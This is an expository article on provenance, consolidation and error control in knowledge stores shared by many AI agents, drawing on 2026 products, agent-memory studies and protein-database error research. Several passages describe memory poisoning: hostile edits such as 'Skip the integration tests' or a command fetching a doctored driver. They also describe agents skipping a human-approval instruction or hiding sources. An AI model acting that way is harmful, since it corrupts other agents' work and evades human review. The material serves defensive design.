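# Epistemic Hygiene for Knowledge Bases That Many AI Agents Read and Write

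## Shared memory for AI agents and how it goes wrong

Epistemic hygiene means habits that keep false or misapplied beliefs from spreading. In a knowledge base that many AI agents read and write, most of these habits are clerical. A person or program has to record where a claim came from and the conditions under which it held, check it before others rely on it, and withdraw it properly if it proves wrong.

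An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. The model reads the task, calls a tool (to open a file or run a command, for example), reads the result and chooses the next step. This text sits in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. The program discards the window when the session ends, and ordinary use does not change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so the next session begins with no trace of the last. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call agents that forget in this way episodic in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep durable records. They point out that forgetting has a safety benefit, because a designer can mostly ignore the past if the current prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its current tool calls.

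Forgetting also wastes work. *Announcing Stack Overflow for Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends twenty minutes on a bug that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, was launching a product and gave no figure for how often this happens, but the mechanism is clear. The obvious remedy is to let agents write down what they learn where other agents can find it.

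### The write-read loop

A shared store is a knowledge base that several agents can read and write. It is made up of entries, each a claim or piece of advice together with any information the store keeps about it.

The loop starts when an agent observes something while working. The unedited log of what it saw and did is the raw record. The agent derives a lesson (a general statement or instruction) from that log and writes it to the store. Later, another agent with a similar task queries the store, and the software copies matching entries into that agent's context window. The second agent acts on them and then writes back, perhaps with a report that the advice worked, a correction, or a new entry.

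Two features of this loop cause most of the trouble. First, the agent reading an entry never saw the session that produced it, so it lacks any context the writer left out. Second, agents write back to the store, so what they read from it feeds into later entries.

In an invented example, an agent is working on a repository whose integration tests run the program against a real database. The machine has two processor cores, and the program talks to the database through version 4.1 of a driver library. When the tests run in parallel, they deadlock, meaning that each holds a lock another needs and none can proceed. The agent runs them one at a time instead, they pass, and it stores the lesson "Always run tests serially".

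The advice is good for that machine. Later, an agent on another team retrieves it. This team has driver 5.0 and sixteen cores, and its tests would run in parallel without problems. The agent follows the entry anyway, and the team loses half an hour per run, or five hours a day at ten runs. The serial tests pass, so nobody gets an error message.

### Five failures in one entry

The first agent's observation came from one repository, one driver version and a two-core machine. The stored sentence omits these scope conditions, the circumstances under which the lesson holds, and the word "always" implies that there are none. Ding and colleagues describe the general problem of an agent distilling a skill from one successful attempt and later replaying it in a situation that it does not fit. They add that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well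 on tests of overall recall. Such tests can therefore miss the loss of scope conditions.

If the second team doubts the entry and wants to check it, it needs the entry's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, when, from which evidence and by what method. If the store kept only the sentence, the team cannot find the original log or tell whether the deadlock occurred once or fifty times, or whether the agent only guessed that there was one. The team then has to investigate again, when it could have looked up the source in two minutes.

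Repetition can then be mistaken for evidence. Suppose five more agents follow the advice, see their tests pass and report that it worked. The entry now appears to have been confirmed by six agents. But tests that pass in parallel will usually pass serially too, so the five reports would have looked the same if the advice were unnecessary. Copying the advice into a second document gives agents another place to find it but adds no evidence. A parallel run on driver 5.0 would test the advice, but the entry discourages agents from trying one.

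The lesson could become outdated even in the repository where it began. Once the repository's owners upgrade to driver 5.0, advice that was correct when the agent wrote it may only slow them down. Recording the driver version helps, but someone still has to notice that the version has changed. According to Ding and colleagues, an old summary can override fresh evidence because it retrieves more strongly and nothing marks it as expired.

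All of this happens without ill will, but edits can also be hostile. A person or agent with write access might change the entry to "Skip the integration tests", or add a command that downloads a doctored driver. Such an entry can go unused for weeks and take effect long after the attacker's session has closed. Ding and colleagues note that filtering the current prompt does not repair the damage, because the stored state is already compromised.

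### Shared stores in 2026

Several companies now offer such stores, mainly for coding agents. Their designs handle some of the five failures much better than others.

Stack Overflow for Agents opened as a beta in June 2026. An agent searches it before starting on an unfamiliar problem and contributes if the search finds nothing. The beta launched with three post types. A Question describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has already tried. A TIL, for "today I learned", records how an agent traced one bug to its root cause. A Blueprint describes a design pattern that works across many similar systems. Blueprints have the highest quality standard because one bad Blueprint can mislead every agent building that kind of system. The agent in the example had material for a TIL but published it as a Blueprint.

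Each agent belongs to a person's Stack Overflow account, and a person is supposed to approve its drafts, but it is unclear how strictly this approval is enforced. According to Stack Overflow, the skill file that agents load includes an instruction to show the draft to the human before publishing. But InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires review and approval. The difference matters because an agent can ignore an instruction in a file more easily than it can get around a server that refuses unapproved posts.

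Stack Overflow's slogan is that agents earn reputation by verifying posts, not by creating them. To verify a post, an agent applies the guidance and reports what worked, what it had to change and under which conditions. If agents report honestly, this directly remedies the problem of lost conditions. Under the detailed rules in the skill file, authors also gain reputation when other users' agents vote for their posts or confirm that they helped, but an agent's activity on its own posts earns nothing. This stops an author from manufacturing support alone, though it would not stop five unconnected users' agents from reporting the same uninformative serial run. In the file, Stack Overflow also tells agents to treat posts as untrusted reference material and to use trust scores as a guide to what to read first.

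EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* reports that agent creation on the service has reached as much as ten times its earlier rate since launch, with a ChatGPT plugin contributing. The show notes for PHP Architect's December 2026 podcast *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* list "playbooks" beside the original post types and mention a private version for company knowledge. They also suggest that agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers.

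Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's product for private company knowledge, now scores each item on its source, age, expertise, cross-checking and human confirmation, and flags items that conflict, according to 商傳媒's *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Stephanie Walter, a HyperFrame Research analyst quoted in the report, warned that the chat threads companies feed into such a product can contain speculation and errors.

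Mozilla.ai introduced an open-source alternative called cq in late March 2026. Its launch post, *cq*, describes agents that query the store before unfamiliar work, propose what they discover, confirm what holds up and flag what has gone stale. Knowledge is supposed to earn trust "through use, not authority". In the post's example, a payment service answers an overly long burst of requests with status code 200, which normally signals success, and puts the error in the body of the reply, so an agent that knows this in advance writes different code.

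*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a draft proposal, describes a fuller design with three layers: a local store for each agent, one for each organisation, and a public commons. Human reviewers decide what enters the commons. Before an entry gets there, the agent strips out details that belong to one organisation. This protects privacy but could also remove scope conditions. In the example, the repository's name can go, but the driver version and the core count have to stay. Wilson's entry format has room for a version, and the sample public entry names a specific release of a graphics library, so the design allows such conditions to be kept. It is unclear whether agents and reviewers can reliably tell an identifying detail from a limiting condition. Wilson also asks that confirmations be independent and come from varied sources, which is the right requirement but hard to enforce.

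cq has changed too. It first required users to keep entries on their own machine or run their own server. In *cq exchange* Mozilla.ai announced a hosted service with private namespaces and a public commons that any agent can query. At that release, outsiders could not add or even nominate entries; Mozilla.ai's staff filled the commons themselves while they built a process for community contributions. That avoids a good deal of vandalism, at the price of a commons with many readers and one writer.

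Tencent's Team Memory is for groups of people and agents who work on the same projects. Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* dates the release of the software that contains it to 3 August 2026. Team Memory keeps four kinds of asset: past conversations, reusable procedures called Skills, a map of the code, and an LLM-Wiki. The LLM-Wiki is an example of a wiki maintained by a language model, which turns source documents into linked pages for agents to consult. Such wikis usually have three layers: sources, pages, and rules for writing the pages. Each page is a consolidation, a shorter rewriting of longer material, and can lose conditions and sources. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot also keeps a memory.

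Team Memory's strength is access control. According to *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026), new assets start out private, and the owner can share them with the team, with chosen users, roles or agents, or with one particular agent. These permissions determine which agents may read an entry, but not where the entry applies. An entry such as "Always run tests serially" could have the correct permissions and still be wrong for most of the agents allowed to read it.

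Kerner found ownership, version and status tracking in Tencent's documentation, but no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already reused, and no way to resolve a conflict between two agents' memories. One developer asked whose version wins when two teammates' agents write contradictory facts about the same module. Tencent Cloud's press release six days later, *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), promotes review before sharing and a console that shows each asset's source, version and usage. Those features would help a team find a bad entry, but the release offers nothing to help agents that have already acted on it.

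### Research on governing stored state

Tencent's gap is common in the research literature. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and coded each by the stages of a stored item's life it mainly covers. One work can count under several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored items | 269 | 62% |
| Writing them | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how agents used them | 88 | 20% |
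| Forgetting them | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back an item and its effects | 27 | 6% |

Of the 435 works, only 72 deal with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, and only 23 focus mainly on multi-agent and shared state. None reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it takes.

The authors call these figures scoping estimates, not a census. The coding involved judgement, though a second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed with the first on stages at a rate of 0.82. The collection probably overstates how common work on governance, rollback, deletion and neighbouring fields is, because the authors aimed most of their searches there. The share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback grew from 12% to 46% over the period, while rollback alone stayed under 10%.

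Counts of papers measure how much attention researchers pay to a topic, and a company could have a good recovery system that it has never written about. But none of those 435 works gives a figure for how likely a team would be to succeed in removing "Always run tests serially" and every document and setting that agents had since based on it.

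## Keeping the raw record apart from the lesson

The agent that ran into the deadlock left a long log and a four-word lesson. A store can keep the log, the lesson or both. The lesson is quick to read, but if it is wrong, readers can find out why only from the log.

### How consolidation loses information

Consolidation usually runs as a loop. A language model receives some recent logs, groups related ones and writes a general statement for each group. It compares these statements with the store's existing entries, then adds, merges, edits or deletes entries. The next round starts from the updated entries, often without the logs they were based on.

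The first rewrite loses information because the model has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows what a later task will need. The model also has to guess at causes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log usually comes with one label, success or failure, which does not show which of its many actions mattered. Later rewrites make both problems worse, because a model editing last month's summary cannot restore a detail that the summary left out or tell which statements began as guesses.

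*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows one entry through such rewrites. The entry was about puzzles in which a frame encloses some of the objects. The first version explained how to mirror the enclosed objects and gave a formula for the coordinates. A later version had a step for recolouring the objects instead, and the last version had a step for shifting them. The instructions for finding the frame stayed almost unchanged, so the entry still looked sound.

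### Damage from repeated rewriting

To rule out bad experience as the cause, Zhang and colleagues built memories from successful runs or correct solutions. The model either consolidated the whole pool in one pass, consolidated each type of task separately, or updated the store batch by batch, as a working agent would. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, consolidating by task type beat the single pass, and updating in batches scored 17 to 38 points below consolidation of the whole pool.

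Their most striking result comes from ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these without memory. The researchers then streamed the same 19 through the consolidation loop, with correct solutions available at every step. Using the resulting memory, GPT-5.4's accuracy on them fell to about 54% (10 of 19 in the tenth round). With memory consolidated in a single pass, it still solved 18 or 19.

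The starting figure of 100% exaggerates the drop, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model happened to solve. Their ten-run repeat is a better guide. It covers 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of streaming and 38.5% after ten, a loss of 20 points with a spread of about five points between runs.

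After the first pass, the average had barely moved, but the memory had made GPT-5.4 more reliable on some puzzles and much worse on others. The model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. Without memory, the chance of ten straight failures on any one of them was at most about one in a thousand. For the average to stay about the same, the model must have solved the other 22 more reliably than before, in roughly 83% of attempts.

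In WebShop, a simulated online shop, performance shows the same decline as the workflow memory grows. The agent's success rate was 0.64 with workflows drawn from 8 examples and 0.20 with workflows drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. Performance did not decline this way with a memory of raw logs. One workflow memory included a procedure for turning result pages until something suitable appeared, with no rule for stopping. Deleting that workflow raised GPT-5.4-mini's successes from 7 to 14 out of 50.

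Newer models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them in OpenCode, a coding agent, where they could freely inspect, revise and delete their own memory.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four rose and then declined, and only Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point. The test had 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's peak gain was one puzzle. Padding the prompts to about 790,000 tokens lowered the score by less than four points, so prompt length does not explain the decline.

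### Why the lessons went bad

Zhang and colleagues found three mechanisms, the first of which is wrong grouping. In one run, 19 puzzles from six families ended up as a single entry about frames. GPT-5.4 was then given a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. It searched for a frame and returned an empty grid, though without memory it had solved the same puzzle in eight lines of code. The model could tell the families apart when it was free to keep raw examples, but it often merged them when it had to write a lesson at every step.

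Rewriting also removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In an ALFWorld store that the small model GPT-5-nano rewrote 200 times, an early entry explained that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. By the end, no entry contained this, and 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to light the target with a desk lamp, which suits 8 of the 48 test tasks. The largest model using the store fell from 41 successes to 22, compared with 19 when it had no memory. A first draft can also lack these conditions, and the section on scope conditions covers how often that happens.

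The third mechanism is overfitting to a narrow stream of inputs. When the researchers kept feeding it puzzles from one family, the memory still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

They also restricted what the consolidating model could see or change, to find out which part of the update causes the damage. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates of one example each. Without any memory, it scored 38.6%.

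| What the consolidating model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| See existing entries, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| See, add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Only add, without seeing existing entries | 70.0% |
| Nothing: the agent reads the raw solutions | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but their figures are less clear. Banning it gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries from the model gained another 20. Hiding entries is impractical for a real store, however, because with eight examples per update it no longer helped, and near-duplicates accumulated until they overflowed the context window. Larger batches did help, but with 32 examples per update and rewriting allowed, accuracy was 59.0%, still well below that of the raw solutions.

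### The case for lessons

A store should not keep only logs, because they grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that long-term use will need some abstraction. Summarising a run once does far less harm than merging and rewriting the summaries. Even the paper's "raw" baselines on the household and shopping tasks were short summaries, one per run, which the agent read side by side. With these summaries, GPT-5.4-mini reached 91% on ALFWorld, against 57% to 75% with three methods that merge lessons across runs.

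Logs also transfer poorly to unfamiliar work. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent memories from benchmarks other than the one being tested. Its average score over six benchmarks was 0.523 with no memory, 0.534 with raw command logs and 0.560 with general insights. The logs lowered its score on two of the six. The agent mostly carried over working habits, such as inspecting an interface first and validating the result, and these are hard to find among the file names in a log.

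Lessons also take less compute to read. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a model trained to consolidate memories matched the 50.0% success rate of another memory system, LightMem, while using an active memory 24.5 times smaller. Both systems consolidate, so the comparison gives no reason to discard the raw logs.

### Keeping both

Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace, a store in which each lesson links to the unaltered log of the run and to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. The system never rewrites a lesson. Across eight test suites, the agent averaged 90.2 with this store, 87.0 with the same lessons but no links, and 79.5 with no memory. On tasks it normally solved without memory, it failed 4.5% of the time with the linked store and 6.5% with the lessons alone. The linked version also included instructions on when to open the logs, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the links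 from that of the instructions.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, went further and stored no lessons. Their agent keeps logs and outcomes, retrieves a few for each task, writes guidance from them if that seems worthwhile, and then discards the guidance. Over nine combinations of model and benchmark, it averaged 59.9%, against 53.5% for stored logs, 49.0% for stored lessons and 49.3% for both. Keeping the guidance instead of discarding it lowered success in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 points.

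Stored lessons helped in one study and hurt in the other, most likely because the evidence came from different kinds of runs. Lee and colleagues drew every lesson from a fixed set of runs that agents had made without memory. Wang and colleagues' agents kept learning from runs that earlier lessons had already influenced, as agents do in a shared store. Discarding lessons does not fully solve this problem, because if bad advice leads an agent into a bad action, that action stays in the log and agents can copy it into the next lesson.

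A shared store still needs lessons, because people and agents need something short to read, dispute and correct. The experiments suggest treating each lesson as a replaceable reading of the logs:

1. Keep every log unaltered, and note in it which entries the agent had read.
2. Write lessons from logs of one task family at a time, and link each lesson to its logs.
3. Consolidate seldom, when a family has gathered enough new logs, and never automatically after each session.
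4. To change a lesson, write a new one from the old and new logs together, without using the previous wording as a draft.

None of these studies tested the four rules together. The fourth has the least direct support, since it rests on the streaming comparisons and on Wang and colleagues' discard test. It also takes more compute, because the model has to reread logs it has already summarised.

### The layered wiki

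The wiki pattern behind products such as Tencent's LLM-Wiki follows the first rule by design. *LLM Wiki*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), describes three layers: source documents, which the model reads but never modifies; linked pages, which it writes and maintains; and a schema, which is a file of instructions it follows. The model ingests new sources, answers queries from the pages, and "lints" the wiki by looking for contradictions, stale claims and missing links.

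In *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory*, Jones (2026) uses the pattern to plan conferences. One folder holds raw event material, another holds pages on speakers, sessions and trends, and the file AGENTS.md contains the schema. Her agents start from the summary pages and open the raw sources only when they need to.

The problem is with the pages that the model writes. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time, and a single source may change 10 to 15 pages, which is close to the streaming condition that did worst in Zhang and colleagues' tests. He also files good answers back into the wiki as new pages, so some pages are based on other pages. A reader commenting on his note asked how to stop constant rewriting from removing nuance or turning hallucinations into accepted fact. Karpathy partly addresses this by reading the summaries and checking the updates himself, but a store that hundreds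 of agents write to may have nobody doing that.

Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, consolidates less often and more cautiously. A job reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts, then writes a new store that the owner can review or discard. The job leaves the original unchanged, but because the original is an input, its mistakes can still affect the new store. The job also replaces contradicted entries "with the latest value", which is a poor rule when both entries are right under different conditions.

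In the test repository, for example, the first log goes into the store unchanged, including the deadlock, driver 4.1 and the two cores. The lesson linked to it now reads "Parallel integration tests deadlocked on driver 4.1 with two cores; a serial run passed." Then an agent on the second team runs the tests in parallel on driver 5.0 with sixteen cores, and they pass. If this newer result overwrites the lesson, the lesson becomes "Run tests in parallel", and the first team's tests deadlock again.

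A model that works from both logs can report both results. It can also see that the driver and the core count changed together, so it can't tell from the logs which one mattered. One parallel run on driver 5.0 with two cores would help separate their effects. The logs also show that the five agents that ran their tests serially and reported success had read the old entry first, so the model can avoid treating their choice as an independent discovery.

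The links will also help anyone who has to trace what agents built on a bad lesson, but they work only for readers with permission to open the logs. If the lesson moves to a public commons and the log stays inside the company, outsiders can see only the entry, so it has to include enough about its origin for them to judge it.

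## Recording where a claim came from

Five provenance fields give an outsider most of the information needed to judge an entry without seeing its log. The table shows these fields for the lesson "Parallel integration tests deadlocked on driver 4.1 with two cores; a serial run passed."

| Field | What a reader can find out | Value for the test lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Which agent wrote the entry, with which model version, and for whom | The first team's coding agent, with its exact model version |
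| Time | When the event happened and when the agent wrote it up | Both on 4 May 2026 |
| Method | Whether the writer observed the claim, inferred it, copied it or heard it from a person | Observed |
| Evidence links | Where to check the claim | Logs of the parallel run and the serial run |
| Parent entries | Which earlier entries the claim rests on | None |

The model version lets a store's owners find everything a faulty model wrote. The store needs both the date of the observation and the date of writing, because an agent may write a summary in November from a log of what was observed in May. If a claim has no parents, the record has to say "none", since a blank could mean that nobody recorded them. If a log is private, the evidence field can still state that it exists and who holds it.

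Method is the hardest field to fill in, because one entry can mix methods. The agent that wrote "Always run tests serially" had observed a serial run pass and inferred the rest. Labeling the whole entry "observed" would be wrong, so each claim in an entry needs its own method and evidence. According to *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017), biological databases generally attach references to a whole record, though a rich record may contain many statements. A reader then cannot tell which statement a reference supports.

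### Existing formats

Designers of shared stores can borrow from several established formats. The most general, *PROV-DM* (2013) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file or an idea. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program. In the example, the log and the lesson are entities, and the test run and the writing of the lesson are activities. The coding agent and the team are both agents in PROV's sense, and PROV has a relation for recording that the coding agent acted on the team's behalf.

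PROV also has a relation called derivation, which links a new entity to an older one that influenced it. Using an entity is not enough to establish derivation. In W3C's example, a painting does not derive from paint that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. Similarly, an agent may retrieve ten entries and rely on only one. PROV can express the difference between use and derivation, but W3C leaves it to others to decide when a derivation exists.

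Nanopublications, a format that life scientists developed for publishing single claims, have three parts. The assertion is the claim, the provenance describes how it came about, and the publication information names who issued this record and when. Keeping the last two separate makes copies recognizable. If the second team's agent reposts the test lesson in a public commons, the publication information names that agent, but the provenance still leads to the first team's run. With a single "author" field, the repost would look like a second discovery. The section on independent support explains how to use provenance to discount copies.

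Wikidata, the knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores statements that each give a value for a property of an item, such as the population of a city. Editors can add qualifiers (the year of the count), references (the census report) and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. A property can have conflicting values, each with its own references. Editors can mark a known error as deprecated and leave it visible, which helps stop someone from importing it again as new.

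The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, has the best model for the method field. Every annotation (a statement about a gene's function) carries an evidence code. IDA, "inferred from direct assay", means a laboratory experiment tested the function. ISS means someone inferred it from similarity to another sequence or structure. IEA, "inferred from electronic annotation", means a program assigned it and no curator reviewed it. A researcher who wants only laboratory results can filter for them. Ordinary hedging words do not allow this. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) ignored terms such as "hypothetical" and "likely" when counting errors because they have no precise definition.

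The codes also separate more reliable annotations from less reliable ones. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated an error rate of 49% for annotations based on sequence similarity and 13% to 18% for the rest. They added errors to the database at known rates, measured how much these lowered the precision of annotations inferred from matching sequences, and used that relationship to estimate how many errors the database already contained.

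### What copying did to protein databases

Biologists can determine a protein's sequence much faster than they can test what the protein does. Programs therefore compare a new sequence with known ones and copy the description of a similar protein. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two ways this fails. The similar protein may have a different function, or its own description may already be wrong. Once a wrong description is in the database, programs can copy it to other proteins.

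Walter Gilks and colleagues named this process error percolation, modelled it in 2002, and concluded that repeated copying steadily lowers a database's quality. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the theory to databases arranged in levels.

In a simplified model, let c be the share of entries that are correct and m the chance that a bad match makes a copy wrong. Assume that programs choose their sources at random and that copying a wrong entry never produces a right one. A new copy is then correct with probability c(1 − m). In a chain of k copies that starts from a correct entry, the last copy is correct with probability (1 − m)^k. If m were 10%, a number invented for illustration, the fifth copy would have a 59% chance of being correct.

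Now suppose that experiments supply a share x of all new entries, always correctly, and copying supplies the rest. A new entry is correct with probability x + (1 − x)(1 − m)c. The database drifts towards the point where new entries are exactly as good as old ones:

long-run share correct = x / (1 − (1 − x)(1 − m))

With x and m both at 10%, this is 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%, so a 10% matching error eventually leaves almost half the database wrong. The decline is slow enough to miss. A database that starts entirely correct is 83% correct after growing tenfold and 72% after growing a hundredfold.

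If programs copied only from experimental entries, 91% of new entries would be correct (the 10% from experiments plus nine-tenths of the other 90%). They can follow that rule only if each entry records its method. The drawback is that the closest experimental entry may be a poorer match than the closest copy. In this example, bad matches would have to rise from 10% to about 53% before the rule did worse in the long run than copying from any entry. Better sources have also helped in practice. According to the review *No wisdom in the crowd*, drawing on accurately annotated model genomes improved the imperfect annotations of the first synthetic bacterial genome.

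Levy and colleagues proposed attaching a probability to each annotation and not copying the least reliable ones. They tested this on 28,088 enzymes whose functions were already recorded. One version of their method gave its top rating to its annotations for 90.6% of the enzymes, and about 0.2% of those annotations were wrong. About 9% of the remaining annotations were wrong, so not copying that small group would have stopped most of the errors from spreading.

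Schnoes and colleagues measured error rates in four databases. They took 7,255 sequences that the databases assigned to 37 well-studied enzyme families, and checked whether each had the sequence patterns and active sites that its assigned function requires. In Swiss-Prot, where curators check entries by hand, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three, which rely largely on automated annotation, average rates ranged from 5% to 63% across six superfamilies (groups of related families). For 10 of the 37 families, at least one database had an error rate above 80%.

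The error rate also rose over time. In GenBank NR, a large archive, almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 had a wrong annotation, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. About 85% of the errors in NR were overpredictions, in which the annotation named a specific function but the evidence supported only membership of a broad group. "Always run tests serially" is likewise a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

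These rates do not apply to proteins in general, because the study covered superfamilies whose members look alike but catalyse different reactions, which makes copying unusually risky. The comparison with Swiss-Prot also makes manual checking look more effective than it is, because Swiss-Prot's curators concentrate on proteins that scientists already know well. The study's classifications still seem sound. Laboratories later tested 27 of the proteins, and the results agreed with the study in 26 cases.

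The databases rarely recorded when a label was copied, so it is harder to establish how much of the error came from copying. Schnoes and colleagues found a sequence labeled "mandelate racemase" that closely resembles a different enzyme, and eleven near-identical sequences had the same label. Copying is the likely explanation, but NR's records do not show how any of the sequences got the label.

A typing error left a clearer trail. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries that contain the misspelling "Putaitve". Of these, 62 fall into eight groups of similar sequences, which points to automated copying. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, used repeated sentences in much the same way, to reconstruct how text had spread through the protein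 database UniProtKB. This would work less well in an agent store, because language models usually rephrase what they copy. Such a store needs links that software records at the time of writing. (The section on corrections covers how the MemClaw system reconstructs derivation chains.)

Missing sources also make errors hard to correct. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong annotations in NR, 96% had not changed and only three had been corrected. Thirteen years later, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) reported that copied annotations often carry no record of their source, so a curator who finds one error cannot easily find its copies. In archives such as GenBank, only the original submitter can correct an entry.

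### Provenance in agent memory

Two systems from 2026 build provenance into agent memory. One of them, *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026), saves each user message unchanged before a language model extracts facts from it. A program that doesn't use a language model marks exact values in the message, such as dates, version numbers and web addresses. The language model then proposes facts, and the software checks each one against its source text. It accepts a fact only if enough of the wording overlaps, exact values match, the subject appears in the text or among known names, and any negation or uncertainty is preserved. Accepted facts keep a link to the message.

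In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the wording overlapped too little or the model had invented a value. They would catch an agent that wrote "driver 4.2" when the log had 4.1. But 67% of the proposed facts contained no exact value, so the strictest check did not apply to them. The audit counted only rejections, so the error rate among the 121 accepted facts is unknown.

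Eywa answered 90.2% of 1,540 questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, and 88.2% of 500 on LongMemEval-S, a similar test. Joshi did not run the system without its source links, so these scores do not show how much the links help. The error analysis is better evidence of their value. Of the 59 failures on LongMemEval-S, 12 came from facts the model never extracted and 27 from facts the search did not retrieve. These faults need different fixes, and because Eywa keeps the original messages, the facts the model missed can still be extracted.

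Eywa checks a fact against its immediate source, while *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces an entry's whole ancestry. It separates relevance (how well an entry matches a query) from admissibility (whether a given agent may use the entry for a given action, considering everything the entry descends from). In the paper's example, one entry records the contents of a poisoned document and a later one summarises that entry. The summary may look harmless, but its chain of parents leads back to the document.

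MAP-Graph first removes entries the agent has no permission to read. It then multiplies each remaining entry's relevance by its path trust, a number between 0 and 1. Path trust is a product of factors such as the trust rating of the least trusted source, the number of rewrites and the reliability of the writer. A poisoned ancestor multiplies path trust by 0.25.

Before the agent acts, MAP-Graph checks the supporting entries again. It requires a path trust of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. With the default settings, an entry with a poisoned ancestor can have a path trust of at most 0.285, which is below all three thresholds.

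An evaluation on 2,700 synthetic tasks compared MAP-Graph with seven alternatives. The most informative alternative stored similar labels on each entry but did not trace that entry's parents.

| System | Success | Exactly right decision | Unsafe actions | Poisoned tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 67.3% | 40.9% | 28.4% | 30.9% |
| Labels on each entry, no tracing | 74.7% | 46.4% | 20.8% | 36.4% |
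| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0% |

"Success" is higher than "exactly right" because it counts any safe intervention when the agent should not have gone ahead. Labels alone did not protect against poisoned material, because the system that used them carried out more of the poisoned tasks than plain search did.

This is still an easy test of provenance. The benchmark supplied the trust labels, and MAP-Graph started each task with an empty memory, so no provenance chain could grow over months. The main results come from a single run with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When another small model was tested on a fifth of the tasks, the version without tracing succeeded slightly more often (88.9% against 86.3%), though MAP-Graph got far more decisions exactly right. The experiment shows how much tracing can help when the labels are right, but not how often they would be right in a working store.

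### Gaps and errors in the record

An agent may leave out a source by accident or on purpose, and in a badly designed store the entry can score higher as a result. In MAP-Graph, an entry with no recorded source gets a default source trust of 0.80. Multiplying that by the default writer reliability of 0.95 gives 0.76, which is enough for an ordinary action. An entry that names one source with a trust rating of 0.60 scores at most 0.57, which is not enough. A store should treat a missing source as a reason for doubt and score the entry below one with a mediocre source.

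Software can fill in most of the fields because it has access to the agent's identity, the model version, the time, the log and the list of entries the agent retrieved. Only the method and the choice of which parents mattered need the agent's judgement. MAP-Graph avoids that choice by listing everything the agent retrieved and every source visible to the agent. This makes a source harder to hide, but it also lets one bad entry among ten discredit a lesson that never relied on it. A store could keep both the full list and a separate list of the parents the agent names. Someone tracing an error could then check the named parents first and then the rest.

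A source may also be real but not support the claim. Schnoes and colleagues found the annotation "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" in three databases, with no source given. The phrase comes from Pfam, a catalogue of protein building blocks, where it labels a group of proteins with many different functions. Out of context, it seems to describe one enzyme that carries out both reactions, but no enzyme in that superfamily does. A check for overlapping words would probably pass this annotation because every word matches the source, so a reader has to know what the label meant in Pfam to catch the mistake.

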